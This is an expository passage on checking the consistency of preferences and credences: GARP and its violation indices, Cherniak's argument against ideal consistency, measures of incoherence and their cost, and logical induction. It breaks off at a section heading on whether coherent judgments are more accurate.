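Economists often have to check whether preferences are consistent using only a record of what someone bought and at what prices. If a consumer buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. The preference is strict if the second basket would have cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one. Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian showed that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they maximize some utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

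Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves of bread $1 in the first week, and a consumer buys four apples and two loaves. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the consumer buys two apples and four loaves. Each basket cost $10 when the consumer bought it, and the other basket would have cost $8. Each week's purchase therefore reveals a strict preference over the other week's, which violates GARP.

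Testing GARP takes little computation. The observer works out which baskets were affordable in which weeks, groups all purchases that lie on a common cycle, and looks for a strict preference within a group. Apart from calculating the basket costs, the test takes time linear in the number of arrows, as finding a cycle does.

Most real records contain some violations, so economists have proposed several indices of how serious these are.

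| Index | What it measures | Value in the example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | Largest share of the budget, the same every week, at which the violation disappears | 0.8 | Polynomial |
| Varian | The same, but with a separate share for each week | 0.8 for one week, 1 for the other | NP-hard |
| Houtman-Maks | Largest number of purchases that satisfy GARP together | 1 of 2 | NP-hard |
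| Minimum cost | Least money's worth of revealed preferences to ignore, as a share of spending | 0.1 | NP-hard |
| Average money pump | Money a trader could extract, as a share of spending, averaged over all cycles | 0.2 | NP-hard |
| Largest money pump | The same, for the worst cycle only | 0.2 | Polynomial |

Most of the results on the first three come from Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*. Afriat's index is easy to compute because the test result can change only when the share equals the cost of another basket at one week's prices divided by what the consumer spent that week. A hundred purchases give at most 9,900 such ratios, so a binary search finds the right one in about 14 GARP tests. Varian's index allows a different share for each purchase, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of purchases.

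The Houtman-Maks index drops whole purchases, much as a feedback vertex set drops options. Cherchye and colleagues showed that it cannot be approximated within a constant factor in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The minimum cost index drops individual revealed preferences. In *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, Shiozawa (2015) proved that computing this index is NP-hard by translating the feedback arc set problem into purchases. Shiozawa also pointed out that approximation methods for feedback arc sets can be used to approximate the index.

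Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the money pump index in 2011 to measure how much of an inconsistent consumer's spending a trader could extract. For example, a trader could buy the second week's basket for $8 at the first week's prices and sell it to the consumer for $10 in the second week. Doing the reverse with the first week's basket earns another $2, so the trader extracts $4 from $20 of spending. Averaging the index over all cycles of inconsistent choices is hard partly because there may be so many. If each of 20 purchases reveals a preference over every other, there are more than 10¹⁷ cycles. Bart Smeulders and his colleagues proved in 2013 that the average is NP-hard to compute. They suggested using the largest or smallest value instead, since either can be found in polynomial time.

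These results matter less for small datasets. Integer programming takes under three seconds to compute the Houtman-Maks, minimum cost and average Varian indices for typical laboratory experiments. But with scanner data from thousands of shopping trips, an economist may have to choose an index partly for how easy it is to compute.

### Choices that follow several criteria

A person whose choices form a cycle may still be following a definite rule, sometimes one that works well. In *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, Demuynck (2010) studied how computationally hard it is to tell whether recorded choices fit each of two kinds of rule that use several criteria.

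Some models of choice allow a person to use different rankings on different occasions. For example, a diner offered chicken or steak tartare chooses chicken, but chooses steak tartare when the menu also has frog's legs. The frog's legs suggest a skilled chef, so the diner trusts the kitchen with raw meat. No single ranking fits both choices, but two rankings do. An observer can check in polynomial time whether a single ranking fits a record of choices. Demuynck proved that checking whether two rankings fit, or any larger fixed number, is NP-complete. For two rankings, the observer has to divide the choices into two groups, each of which fits a single ranking. Checking a given division is quick, but 30 recorded choices allow about half a billion divisions.

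The other kind of rule applies its criteria in a fixed order, each eliminating some of the remaining options. Suppose an arbitrator first rejects any option if an alternative would leave someone better off and nobody worse off, then picks the fairest of the rest. If the first test eliminates a when c is available, while a is fairer than b and b is fairer than c, the arbitrator chooses c over a, a over b and b over c. These choices form a cycle, although the arbitrator applies the same two criteria in the same order every time. Testing whether choices fit such a rule is NP-complete with three or more criteria if every choice picks out one option, and even with a single criterion if the arbitrator may declare several options equally acceptable.

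Observers can therefore detect a cycle easily but may find it hard to tell whether a simple rule produced it. Demuynck suggests integer programming for records of moderate size. He also uses the complexity results to explain why economists have struggled to characterize these rules with simple axioms like GARP.

### Utility functions that are easy to maximize

Purchases that satisfy GARP maximize some utility function, but finding that maximum might take more computation than any consumer can do. If goods come in whole units and each has a fixed value, choosing the most valuable basket within a budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Critics of standard consumer theory can therefore argue that real people cannot be maximizing utility.

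Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman showed in 2011 that if any utility function explains a finite record of purchases, then so does one that a consumer could maximize in polynomial time. Purchase records alone therefore cannot show that a consumer's problem is computationally hard. For goods that can be bought in any quantity, such as flour, the result follows from Afriat's work. He constructed one linear function per purchase and defined utility as the smallest of their values, which a consumer can maximize with a linear program. When goods come only in whole units, that utility function can be hard to maximize, so Echenique, Golovin and Wierman constructed a different one.

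Their theorem weakens the critics' argument, because it means that any purchase record standard theory allows can be explained by some tractable utility function. But it does not show that people's actual utility functions are easy to maximize. Two functions that explain the same record can predict different purchases at new prices, and the consumer may have the harder one. A consumer who tried to maximize a hard function and sometimes failed might violate GARP, just as an agent that plans poorly can seem to have incoherent preferences.

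## Cherniak's argument that ideal consistency is infeasible

Critics of consumer theory argue that people cannot be maximizing utility because the calculation is too hard. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a similar argument about beliefs, but he concluded that philosophers had set the wrong standard, not that people are irrational. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asked how rational a creature has to be to count as having beliefs and desires at all. In 1986 he developed the paper into a book of the same name, which draws on complexity theory. His argument has four steps:

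1. Every agent has limited memory and time.
2. Keeping a set of beliefs perfectly consistent can take more time than any such agent has.
3. Rationality does not require an agent to do what it cannot do.
4. Rationality therefore requires something weaker than perfect consistency.

Cherniak calls the first step the "finitary predicament". It would apply even to a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe, so it does not depend on the weaknesses of human brains.

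The weaker standard must still require some inference and some consistency, because people predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires. Cherniak's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire" so that his opponent will run to save a hidden photograph and reveal where it is. Holmes could not predict this from her beliefs if she might draw no conclusions from them, or might hold any number of contradictory beliefs. But if having beliefs required drawing every useful conclusion from them, no human would have beliefs.

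### The minimal conditions

Cherniak's standard lies between these extremes. It requires an agent to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. The agent must also make some of the sound inferences that would help it choose those actions, and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. Suppose someone believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that they will drown if the dam breaks. A person who never drew even useful conclusions from such beliefs would not really have them.

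Cherniak adds that the agent must avoid enough of the actions that make no sense given its beliefs. Without this condition, a creature that moved at random could count as having any beliefs attributed to it, because it would eventually do something that fitted them.

Cherniak gives three reasons for not requiring perfect consistency. First, people do not conclude that someone has no beliefs when they find one inconsistency. Similarly, mathematicians had failed to work out whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of number theory, but nobody denied that they accepted the axioms. Second, a theorist who required perfect consistency would be unable to predict what anyone does. Third, an agent that tried to achieve it would be irrational, because it would neglect more urgent matters, such as staying alive.

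### The calculation for 138 beliefs

The best-known part of the argument is a calculation that Cherniak (1988) sets out in full in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*. He imagines an ideal computer that tests beliefs for consistency with a truth table, checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second and Cherniak takes a proton to be 10⁻¹³ centimetres across, so the computer checks about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it can check slightly fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines.

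A truth table for 138 logically independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, which is more than 3 × 10⁴¹, so the machine cannot finish it. The exact assumptions make little difference. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit by one proposition, and making the machine a million times as fast raises it by 20.

People have far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak estimates that an adult mind holds about 2.3 million words, concepts, facts, memories and goals. Most of these are memories of events. He assumes that a person learns something every waking minute for 70 years and forgets nine-tenths of it. Comparing every pair of 2.3 million items, at one pair a second, would take about 84,000 years. Checking pairs would also miss inconsistencies that involve more than two beliefs, as in the train example.

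### Better methods and easier beliefs

Truth tables are one of the slowest ways to check consistency. Finger and De Bona's solver checked credences over 400 basic sentences in under a second, whereas a truth table for that many sentences would have about 10¹²⁰ lines. Cherniak's calculation therefore shows that checking 138 beliefs with a truth table is infeasible, but it doesn't show that other methods would fail.

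The argument relies on the hardness results for SAT to show that no method of checking consistency is fast on all sets of beliefs, and those results assume that P differs from NP.

Cherniak also cites Church's theorem, which does not depend on a particular method or an unproved assumption. Standard models of rationality require an agent to work out, in finite time, whether any given sentence of first-order logic follows from its beliefs. The theorem shows that no algorithm can do this, however fast the computer. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of whether an ideally rational agent would have to do something no algorithm can.

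These results concern checking every possible set of beliefs, but an agent has to check only its own. If its beliefs form small clusters with few links between them, checking them takes little computation. Cherniak discusses a similar point about testing software. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, is very slow on some inputs, but Stephen Smale proved that such inputs are in a sense rare. A tester can therefore sample typical inputs instead of proving that a program always works. However, the tester has to decide which inputs matter, and Cherniak thinks this depends on human goals that are hard to define precisely.

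The same difficulty affects claims about how hard human beliefs are to check. Cherniak agrees with the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson that beliefs are densely interconnected, which would make checking harder. But in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), Cherniak argues that memory keeps many beliefs in separate compartments, so inconsistencies between them can go unnoticed.

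The second step of the argument is therefore true only in a limited form. No finite agent can be sure of staying consistent whatever it comes to believe, but a particular agent may be able to check the beliefs it has. Cherniak's point about more urgent matters does not depend on hardness results, because a consistency check that takes an hour is too long for someone who has ten minutes to get away from the dam.

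### How much is "some"?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection. Cherniak begins his answer by placing the minimal standard among several others.

| Standard | Inferences it requires | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure | Every consequence of the agent's beliefs | No finite agent |
| Ideal rationality | Every inference that seems useful | No finite agent |
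| Pragmatic rationality | Every inference that seems useful and is feasible | A finite agent that is never careless |
| Minimal rationality | Some inferences that seem useful | Any agent with beliefs |
| Assent theory | None | Anyone who affirms sentences |

People still have beliefs even though they often fall short of pragmatic rationality, for instance by forgetting something they proved a page earlier. The "some" inferences that Cherniak requires of an agent are therefore fewer than all the useful and feasible ones. He leaves the exact amount to psychology. A theory of which inferences an agent finds easy, together with a theory of its memory, predicts which ones it will make. Cherniak imagines a trumpet player who knows that the noise angers the landlord. If the player has this in mind while playing, failing to conclude that the landlord will be angry would be very strange. The failure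 is less serious if the player has not yet considered the two beliefs together.

This answer makes the standard depend on the kind of agent. In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak argues that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but that no particular one is required. An inference that is easy for one agent might be impossible for another. In *The Universality of Logic*, Evnine (2001) objects that this allows a creature to do advanced logic while being unable to infer A from "A and B". Evnine argues that any creature able to grasp theories needs a concept of "and" that permits this inference, and makes similar arguments for "or", "if" and "not". If Evnine is right, the inferences an agent must be able to make include a fixed core of simple ones, but making these does not come close to ensuring consistency.

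A more damaging objection is that the minimal standard explains too little. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* describes why the standard is hard to strengthen. If a rational agent must believe every direct consequence of its beliefs, it must also believe the direct consequences of those consequences, and so on. Since long proofs consist of short steps, this requirement can turn back into the ideal one. Hoek avoids this by counting an inference as direct only if it takes no effort at all, such as inferring that tigers are striped from the belief that tigers and zebras are striped. A chain of such inferences also takes no effort, so the rule does not require someone who believes that a box holds 13 cartons of a dozen eggs to believe that it holds 156 eggs.

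The remaining problem is to say when inference begins to take effort. Many theories treat beliefs as sentences and limit the number of inference steps or the length of sentences, but Hoek notes that nothing in these theories favours one limit over another. Hoek instead proposes linking beliefs by the questions they answer.

Cherniak accepts that the minimal conditions predict little without a psychological theory to go with them. Returning to the ideal standard would not fix this weakness, because its predictions, though definite, are sometimes wrong. As Hoek points out, an ideally rational person would not buy a calculator and would know how to solve a Rubik's cube on seeing it.

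### Does "ought" imply "can"?

The third step of Cherniak's argument applies the principle that "ought implies can" to reasoning. If an inference would take longer than the life of the universe, failing to make it does not count against an agent.

The philosopher Richard Feldman rejected this principle for beliefs, arguing in 2000 that some requirements come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, even if some can't, and Feldman thought believers likewise ought to believe what their evidence supports, whether or not they can help what they believe. On this view, consistency could be part of believing well even if nobody can fully achieve it.

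The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one can judge a set of beliefs separately from the person who holds it. If a company's accounts do not balance, they contain an error, even if no accountant could have found it in the time available. Cherniak leaves room for this distinction by allowing that a believer may be open to criticism for a kind of inconsistency and yet be rational given practical limits. The principle that "ought implies can" limits what one can reasonably blame an agent for or advise it to do, but it does not show that an inconsistent set of beliefs is as good as a consistent one.

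An ideal that nobody can reach may also be useful for ranking agents, much as engineers compare engines by how close they come to perfect efficiency. Julia Staffel defends this use of the ideal for credences. Cherniak is sceptical of treating ideal rationality as an approximation. Economists often compare it to the ideal gas laws, which approximate how real gases behave, but he thinks a better comparison is often phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed was released in burning. When choosing the best action depends on a problem as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, he sees no reason to expect people to choose it more often than they would by chance.

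Cherniak's argument is a good objection to predicting behaviour from the ideal, but not to ranking agents by how close they come to it. A ranking requires only a measure of each agent's distance from the ideal, even if every agent is far from it. In practice, computing that distance can itself be intractable, as it is when the distance is the smallest change that would make a set of preferences consistent. An observer may therefore be unable to tell which of two agents is closer to the ideal.

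### Clutter and cost

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman gave a different reason for not drawing every consequence of one's beliefs. From "it is raining" it follows that it is raining or cats can fly, that it is raining or the moon is square, and so on without end. Each consequence is easy to infer, but storing them all would use up memory and make important beliefs harder to find. Harman concluded that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivialities.

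Cherniak also discusses useless inferences, but he objects that making them takes time away from something better. If a device could derive any consequence instantly and without effort, Cherniak's objection to drawing every consequence would disappear, but Harman's would remain, because the agent would still have to store the results. The agent would do better to consult the device when a question came up.

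However, avoiding clutter does not justify leaving inconsistencies in place, because a consistency check adds only one fact to memory and repairing an inconsistency may remove beliefs. Harman too justified tolerating inconsistency by appealing to people's limited time and ability. He thought that someone who finds an inconsistency and sees no good way to repair it may reasonably keep the beliefs for the time being.

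### Later definitions for finite reasoners

Others have tried to define the standard for finite agents more precisely. In 1988 Doyle, who had developed the truth maintenance system of 1979, began to formalize parts of limited rationality as precisely as theorists had formalized ideal rationality. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, propose a logic in which an agent extends its beliefs by a finite computation. The logic allows any computation that meets certain constraints, so it can describe agents with different abilities. One agent can then reason soundly about another's beliefs by simulating its computation. This makes precise Cherniak's idea that "some" depends on the agent, but the choice of computation must still come from outside the logic.

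In *Almost Ideal*, Dantas (2016) keeps a demanding standard but applies it to what a reasoner would believe in the long run. For some logics, a finite reasoner can only approach maximum rationality as it continues to reason. Since this could take any amount of time, Dantas argues that theories of rationality should also compare how much computation different ways of reasoning require.

He tested this idea with a simulated game in which an agent explores a cave with hidden pits and a monster. A breeze means a pit is nearby, and a stench means the monster is. One agent updated its credences as a Bayesian would. The other held outright beliefs and withdrew them when it found stronger reasons against them. Over 1,000 trials for each size of cave, both agents' scores levelled off at about two-thirds of the maximum. The Bayesian agent's running time grew exponentially with the size of the cave,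 while the other agent's grew polynomially.

The result shows that an agent can sometimes save much computation without losing performance, although it comes from a single game. As with Cherniak's truth tables, the method may account for some of the growth. The Bayesian agent listed every combination of pits in the unexplored squares next to those it had visited, 512 in one of Dantas's examples. In another, the squares split into two independent groups, so two tables of 32 combinations were enough.

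## How much incoherence costs the agent that has it

Since no finite agent can be sure of staying coherent, it matters how much harm its remaining incoherence does. The agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can lose ten cents on two $1 bets. With $1,000 bets it would lose $100 on the same credences, so the dollar loss alone does not measure its incoherence. A useful measure either compares the loss with the size of the bets, or ignores bets and compares the agent's credences with coherent ones.

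### Measures of incoherence

*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the sure loss by the money that either the agent or its opponent puts at risk. In the rain example, the agent pays $1.10 for the two bets, so its rate of loss is 0.10/1.10, or about 9%. The opponent puts up the other $0.90 of the $2 in possible payouts, so its rate of profit is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%.

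The other approach measures how far the credences have to move to become coherent. The agent has to cut its two credences by a total of 0.1, so its distance from coherence, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.1. This matches the ten cents because the distance always equals the largest sure loss when no single stake exceeds $1. Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger proved this in 2015, and *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) describes their result.

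The loss cannot be larger than the distance. If an agent's credences are 0.1 away from a coherent set, then any collection of bets with stakes of up to $1 costs it at most ten cents more at its own prices than at the coherent ones. No collection of bets loses money in every world at coherent prices, so at the agent's own prices there is always some world in which it loses ten cents or less. Showing that an opponent can extract the full ten cents takes linear programming.

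The measures give different results when an agent has more than one incoherence. Suppose the agent also has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.5 that it will land tails.

| Measure | Rain only | Rain and coin |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss as a share of the agent's outlay | 9% | 9% |
| Sure loss as a share of the opponent's outlay | 11% | 11% |
| Largest sure loss with stakes of up to $1, or total absolute change | 0.10 | 0.20 |
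| Smallest total of squared changes | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The second incoherence doesn't change the first two measures, because the opponent earns no more per dollar by exploiting both incoherences. Some of an agent's credences may also have no effect on these measures at all. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), also by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, considers credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The opponent earns 3/7 of its outlay by betting only on the first two, but only 1/3 by betting on all three. A rate shows how fast an opponent could take an agent's money, whereas the distance is more useful for adding up losses over many separate decisions.

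An agent can also be incoherent over time if its credence today differs from the average credence it expects to have after learning more. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if the two differ by D, an opponent can extract at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth as a sure loss. For example, if the agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 today but expects to give it 0.5 on average tomorrow, D is 0.1 and the fraction is about 9%. According to the paper, this difference does not imply that either credence is inaccurate.

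### How much accuracy coherence guarantees

Moving from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) lowers the agent's total squared error by 0.005 whether or not it rains. That is only about 1% of the original error, which is 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Nearly all of the error comes from uncertainty about the weather, which checking for coherence doesn't reduce.

The 0.005 is the squared distance between the two sets of credences. On a graph of credence in rain against credence in no rain, the coherent credences form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends are the two possible truths. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.5) is (0.55, 0.45). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the old credences to either truth equals the squared distance from the new credences plus 0.005.

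No other coherent credences guarantee a larger reduction in error. For example, (0.6, 0.4) lowers the error by 0.09 if it rains but raises it by 0.11 if it does not. An agent that thinks it knows which of its credences was mistaken may do better by correcting that one, but the gain depends on the agent being right.

Because the guaranteed gain is a squared distance, it shrinks quickly as credences approach coherence. An agent with credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.7 in no rain could lower its error by a guaranteed 0.125, which is 24% of the error if it rains and 17% if it does not. Its credences exceed a coherent total by 0.5 instead of 0.1, so it is five times as far from coherence, but its guaranteed gain is 25 times as large. An agent that cares about accuracy therefore has a strong reason to fix large incoherences and a weak one to fix small ones. These figures cover only the gains that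 logic guarantees, and measuring how much accuracy improves in practice requires data on real forecasts.

### Getting closer without getting there

Becoming less incoherent does not always help an agent that cannot become fully coherent. Suppose its credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which add up to 1.1. Changing them to 0.2 and 0.75 brings the sum to 0.95, which is closer to the coherent total of 1, but if it rains, their squared error is 1.20 instead of 0.41.

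De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, such as moving straight toward the nearest coherent credences, with distance measured in a way that matches the measure of accuracy. In 2018 they showed that the same change can both improve an agent's accuracy and reduce its exposure to sure loss. In the rain example, going halfway takes the agent to (0.575, 0.475). Its largest sure loss falls by half, from ten cents to five, and its error falls by 0.00375 in either weather, which is three quarters of the guaranteed gain from going all the way.

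In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek accepts the general strategy but would replace the Dutch book measure with scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which measure accuracy. With either measure, an agent can use the result to decide which way to adjust its credences only if it can find the nearest coherent ones. If it could find them with little computation, it would have little reason to move only part of the way toward them.

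### Does learning undo the progress?

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that Bayesian updating can turn a relatively coherent agent into a relatively incoherent one, depending on what it happens to observe. In Babic's example, two agents spread their credence over the possible biases of a coin, from 0 (always heads) to 1 (always tails). A coherent agent's total credence must be 1. Agent A gives bias θ a weight of 1/(1 − θ), which adds up to infinity. Agent B gives it 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which adds up to π, so B is closer to coherence.

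Both agents then toss the coin once and multiply each weight by the probability of the result under that bias. If the coin lands heads, A's weights all become 1, which makes A perfectly coherent, while B's total is π/2. If it lands tails, A's total is still infinite and B's is again π/2. Which agent is more coherent therefore depends on how the coin lands. Babic argues that a judgment about rationality should not depend on luck in this way.

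B gets closer to coherence whichever way the coin lands, so the example concerns the ranking of the two agents and does not show B getting worse. It also omits the rescaling step of ordinary Bayesian updating, without which even a coherent agent becomes incoherent. For example, if an agent starts with equal weight on every bias, its weights total 1 before the toss and 1/2 after it.

Babic deliberately leaves out rescaling, because it would erase the incoherence that the example is meant to track. Babic concludes that if agents do rescale, all that matters is whether the total of their credences is finite, and being nearly coherent is no better than being far from coherent. That conclusion is too strong. An incoherent agent can still lose money before it updates, and Babic finds this Dutch book argument compelling. Rescaling also does not repair every kind of incoherence, and a bounded agent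 with a finite list of credences never has an infinite total.

De Bona and Staffel reply by changing the updating rule. They consider two agents, Jane and Clara, who both have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two credences should add up to 0.9, the credence in B, but their sum is 0.8, which exposes each agent to a sure loss of ten cents. On learning B, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A, and Clara plans to have 0.3. Jane's plan fits one of the nearest coherent sets of credences and adds nothing to the sure loss, while Clara's raises it to 23 cents. Any planned credence from 4/9 to 5/9 would have added nothing.

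De Bona and Staffel prove that such a plan always exists. An agent that follows it has coherent credences after learning the evidence, and an agent that was already coherent updates as a Bayesian would. Incoherence therefore need not spread when an agent learns, though finding a plan that prevents the spread may take as much computation as repairing the incoherence.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Its credences add up to only 0.9, but it can still use the ordinary Bayesian calculation. If the first outcome is ruled out, it divides 0.3 by 0.6 and gets credence 0.5 in the second. Schervish and colleagues show that when the total is below 1, conditional credences calculated this way never raise the opponent's rate of profit from betting against the agent.

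### From incoherence to expected loss

A sure loss is what an opponent could take, not what the agent should expect to lose. A rough estimate of the tolerance loss is

tolerance loss = number of decisions affected × stake × size of the incoherence

where the size is the loss per dollar at stake.

Incoherence doesn't change many decisions. In the umbrella example, the agent should take the umbrella if its credence in rain is above 0.3. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can estimate the chance of rain as either 0.6 or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It takes the umbrella in both cases, so the incoherence leaves it no worse off.

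Suppose the umbrella is heavy, so taking it is worth only 4.5 instead of 7. The break-even credence rises to 0.55, and the decision now depends on which credence the agent uses. If 0.6 is the better estimate but the agent uses 0.5, it leaves the umbrella at home and gets an expected utility of 4 instead of 4.5. The loss of 0.5 is 5% of the stake (the difference of 10 between a dry walk and a soaking).

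If the break-even points of an agent's decisions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in ten falls between 0.5 and 0.6. Even if the agent always uses the worse estimate, it loses an average of 5% of the stake in those decisions and nothing in the others. Over 1,000 decisions with $10 at stake in each, it loses 100 × $10 × 0.05 = $50. An opponent who knew the agent's credences and could choose the bets would exploit the incoherence in every decision and take 1,000 × $10 × 0.1 = $1,000. Halving the incoherence would cut the $50 loss to a quarter but the $1,000 loss only to half.

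An agent whose decisions cluster around a break-even point of 0.55 would lose more than $50. Levinstein argues more generally, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, that the right measure of a credence's expected loss depends on the decisions the agent expects to face. Using the formula therefore requires an estimate of the agent's circumstances as well as its incoherence. The formula also omits the cost of repairing the incoherence, which the agent has to weigh against the loss.

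### Why become more coherent rather than less?

Calling these amounts losses assumes that the agent has reason to avoid them, which is less obvious for incoherent preferences than for incoherent credences. The job candidate ends up $60 poorer with the original contract, but preferred each new contract to the last, even after paying for it. It is therefore unclear why the candidate should object to the $60 and not to the preferences that led to paying it.

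If someone values an apple at both $1 and $2, they should be willing to swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, or to do the reverse. By repeating such swaps, they can move between any amounts of money while considering each swap fair. They therefore seem committed to valuing all amounts equally, which would leave them with no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

This argument concludes that the last contract is better than the first because each swap was an improvement. That inference requires transitive preferences, which the candidate lacks. Comparing the two contracts directly does not require transitivity, and the candidate prefers a contract to the same contract with $60 less. That preference is a reason to avoid the full round of swaps. It is also a reason not to become less coherent, since more cycles would create more opportunities for the same loss.

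This reason is limited because it does not show which preference to change. An agent that has incoherent credences and cares about accuracy has a further reason to change them, because moving to the nearest coherent credences makes it more accurate whatever the facts are and whatever it prefers.

### Credences that no efficient trader can exploit

Measures of incoherence count ignorance of mathematics as incoherence. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.1 to each of the ten possible values of a distant digit of π. Coherence requires credence 1 in the correct value and 0 in the others, so the agent's distance from coherence is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. An opponent who makes a $1 bet for or against each value at the agent's odds could win $1.80, but can be sure of winning it only by computing the digit.

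*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) bases a standard of rationality on this limit to what opponents can exploit. Each day, a reasoner sets a price for every sentence in a formal language such as arithmetic, while a slow process proves theorems one by one. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount.

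The usual Dutch book standard rules out any sure loss, however small or hard to find. A logical inductor may price a sentence at $0.60 and its negation at $0.50 today, because a trader who notices gains only a limited amount. It cannot keep making mistakes of that size forever if an efficient trader can find them. Its credences may be incoherent on any particular day, but they become coherent in the limit.

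Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner learns many patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the reasoner eventually gives each possible digit a credence of about 0.1. It also learns that a program cannot output both 0 and 1, so its credences in the two outputs add up to at most about 1 before it has run the program. Coherence in the limit alone would not guarantee this, because a reasoner could be certain of both outputs until the program finished and only then correct itself.

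Their algorithm sets prices by simulating traders that would exploit them. Each day it adds more strategies from a list of all polynomial-time trading strategies and gives each a budget that caps its losses. It combines their trades into those of a single trader and looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the algorithm can raise the price of anything the trader wants to buy, up to $1, where buying can't make a profit, and lower the price of anything it wants to sell, down to $0, where selling can't. The gains the algorithm allows shrink fast enough that their total stays finite. Because the other strategies' losses are capped, any one strategy with unlimited profits would give the combined trader unlimited profits too, so no strategy can have them.

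The algorithm takes an enormous amount of computation because it simulates a growing number of strategies and searches for suitable prices by brute force. With 100 possible prices for each of 20 sentences, there would be 10⁴⁰ combinations to try. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and note that it gives only poor bounds on how fast the credences improve. The algorithm shows only that a computable reasoner can meet the standard.

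MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that a theory of mathematical uncertainty should also cover how to trade the quality of credences against the computation they require. MacFie proposes fixing a limit on running time and choosing the method with the best average score over a class of questions. The average is taken over a class because, for a single question, the best method is trivially the one that prints the right answer. This standard applies to an agent with a definite limit on computation, but using it requires knowing how often each question comes up.

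### Decisions that keep their promises

Logical induction partly inspired the theory of learning over many decisions that Oesterheld and colleagues call bounded inductive rationality. Each strategy the agent considers, or hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
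- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it often enough to justify rejecting it. The rewards from those tests must fall short of the hypothesis's promises by a total that grows without limit.

The algorithm holds an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises and bids 0.9 but earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. The algorithm gives every hypothesis a small allowance so that it can bid again. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, but the total allowance per decision shrinks toward zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run.

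Running the auction takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes at most about g(t) steps at decision t, the agent needs about g(t) steps times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that competes with every strategy that runs in about g(t) steps must itself take more than that.

The agent that needs less computation has a weaker guarantee against losses. If it can always decline a bet and lose nothing, its average loss per decision falls to zero. Its total loss may still grow without limit, for instance if it loses a dollar at the 10th decision, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on. A logical inductor cannot lose an unlimited amount to an efficient trader whose own losses are capped. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would make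 the agent coherent in the way logical inductors are.

Neither theory limits how much an agent can lose by a given date. An agent could lose money on every bet in its first year and still meet either theory's standard. So neither theory provides the numbers needed to estimate how much an agent loses by tolerating incoherence.

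## Whether coherent judgments are more accurate

Repairing a small incoherence guarantees only a small gain in accuracy. Coherent people might still be much more accurate than incoherent ones, for example because people who know a subject well seldom contradict themselves about it. Psychologists have looked for this link in people, and computer scientists in language models.

### Two standards for judgment

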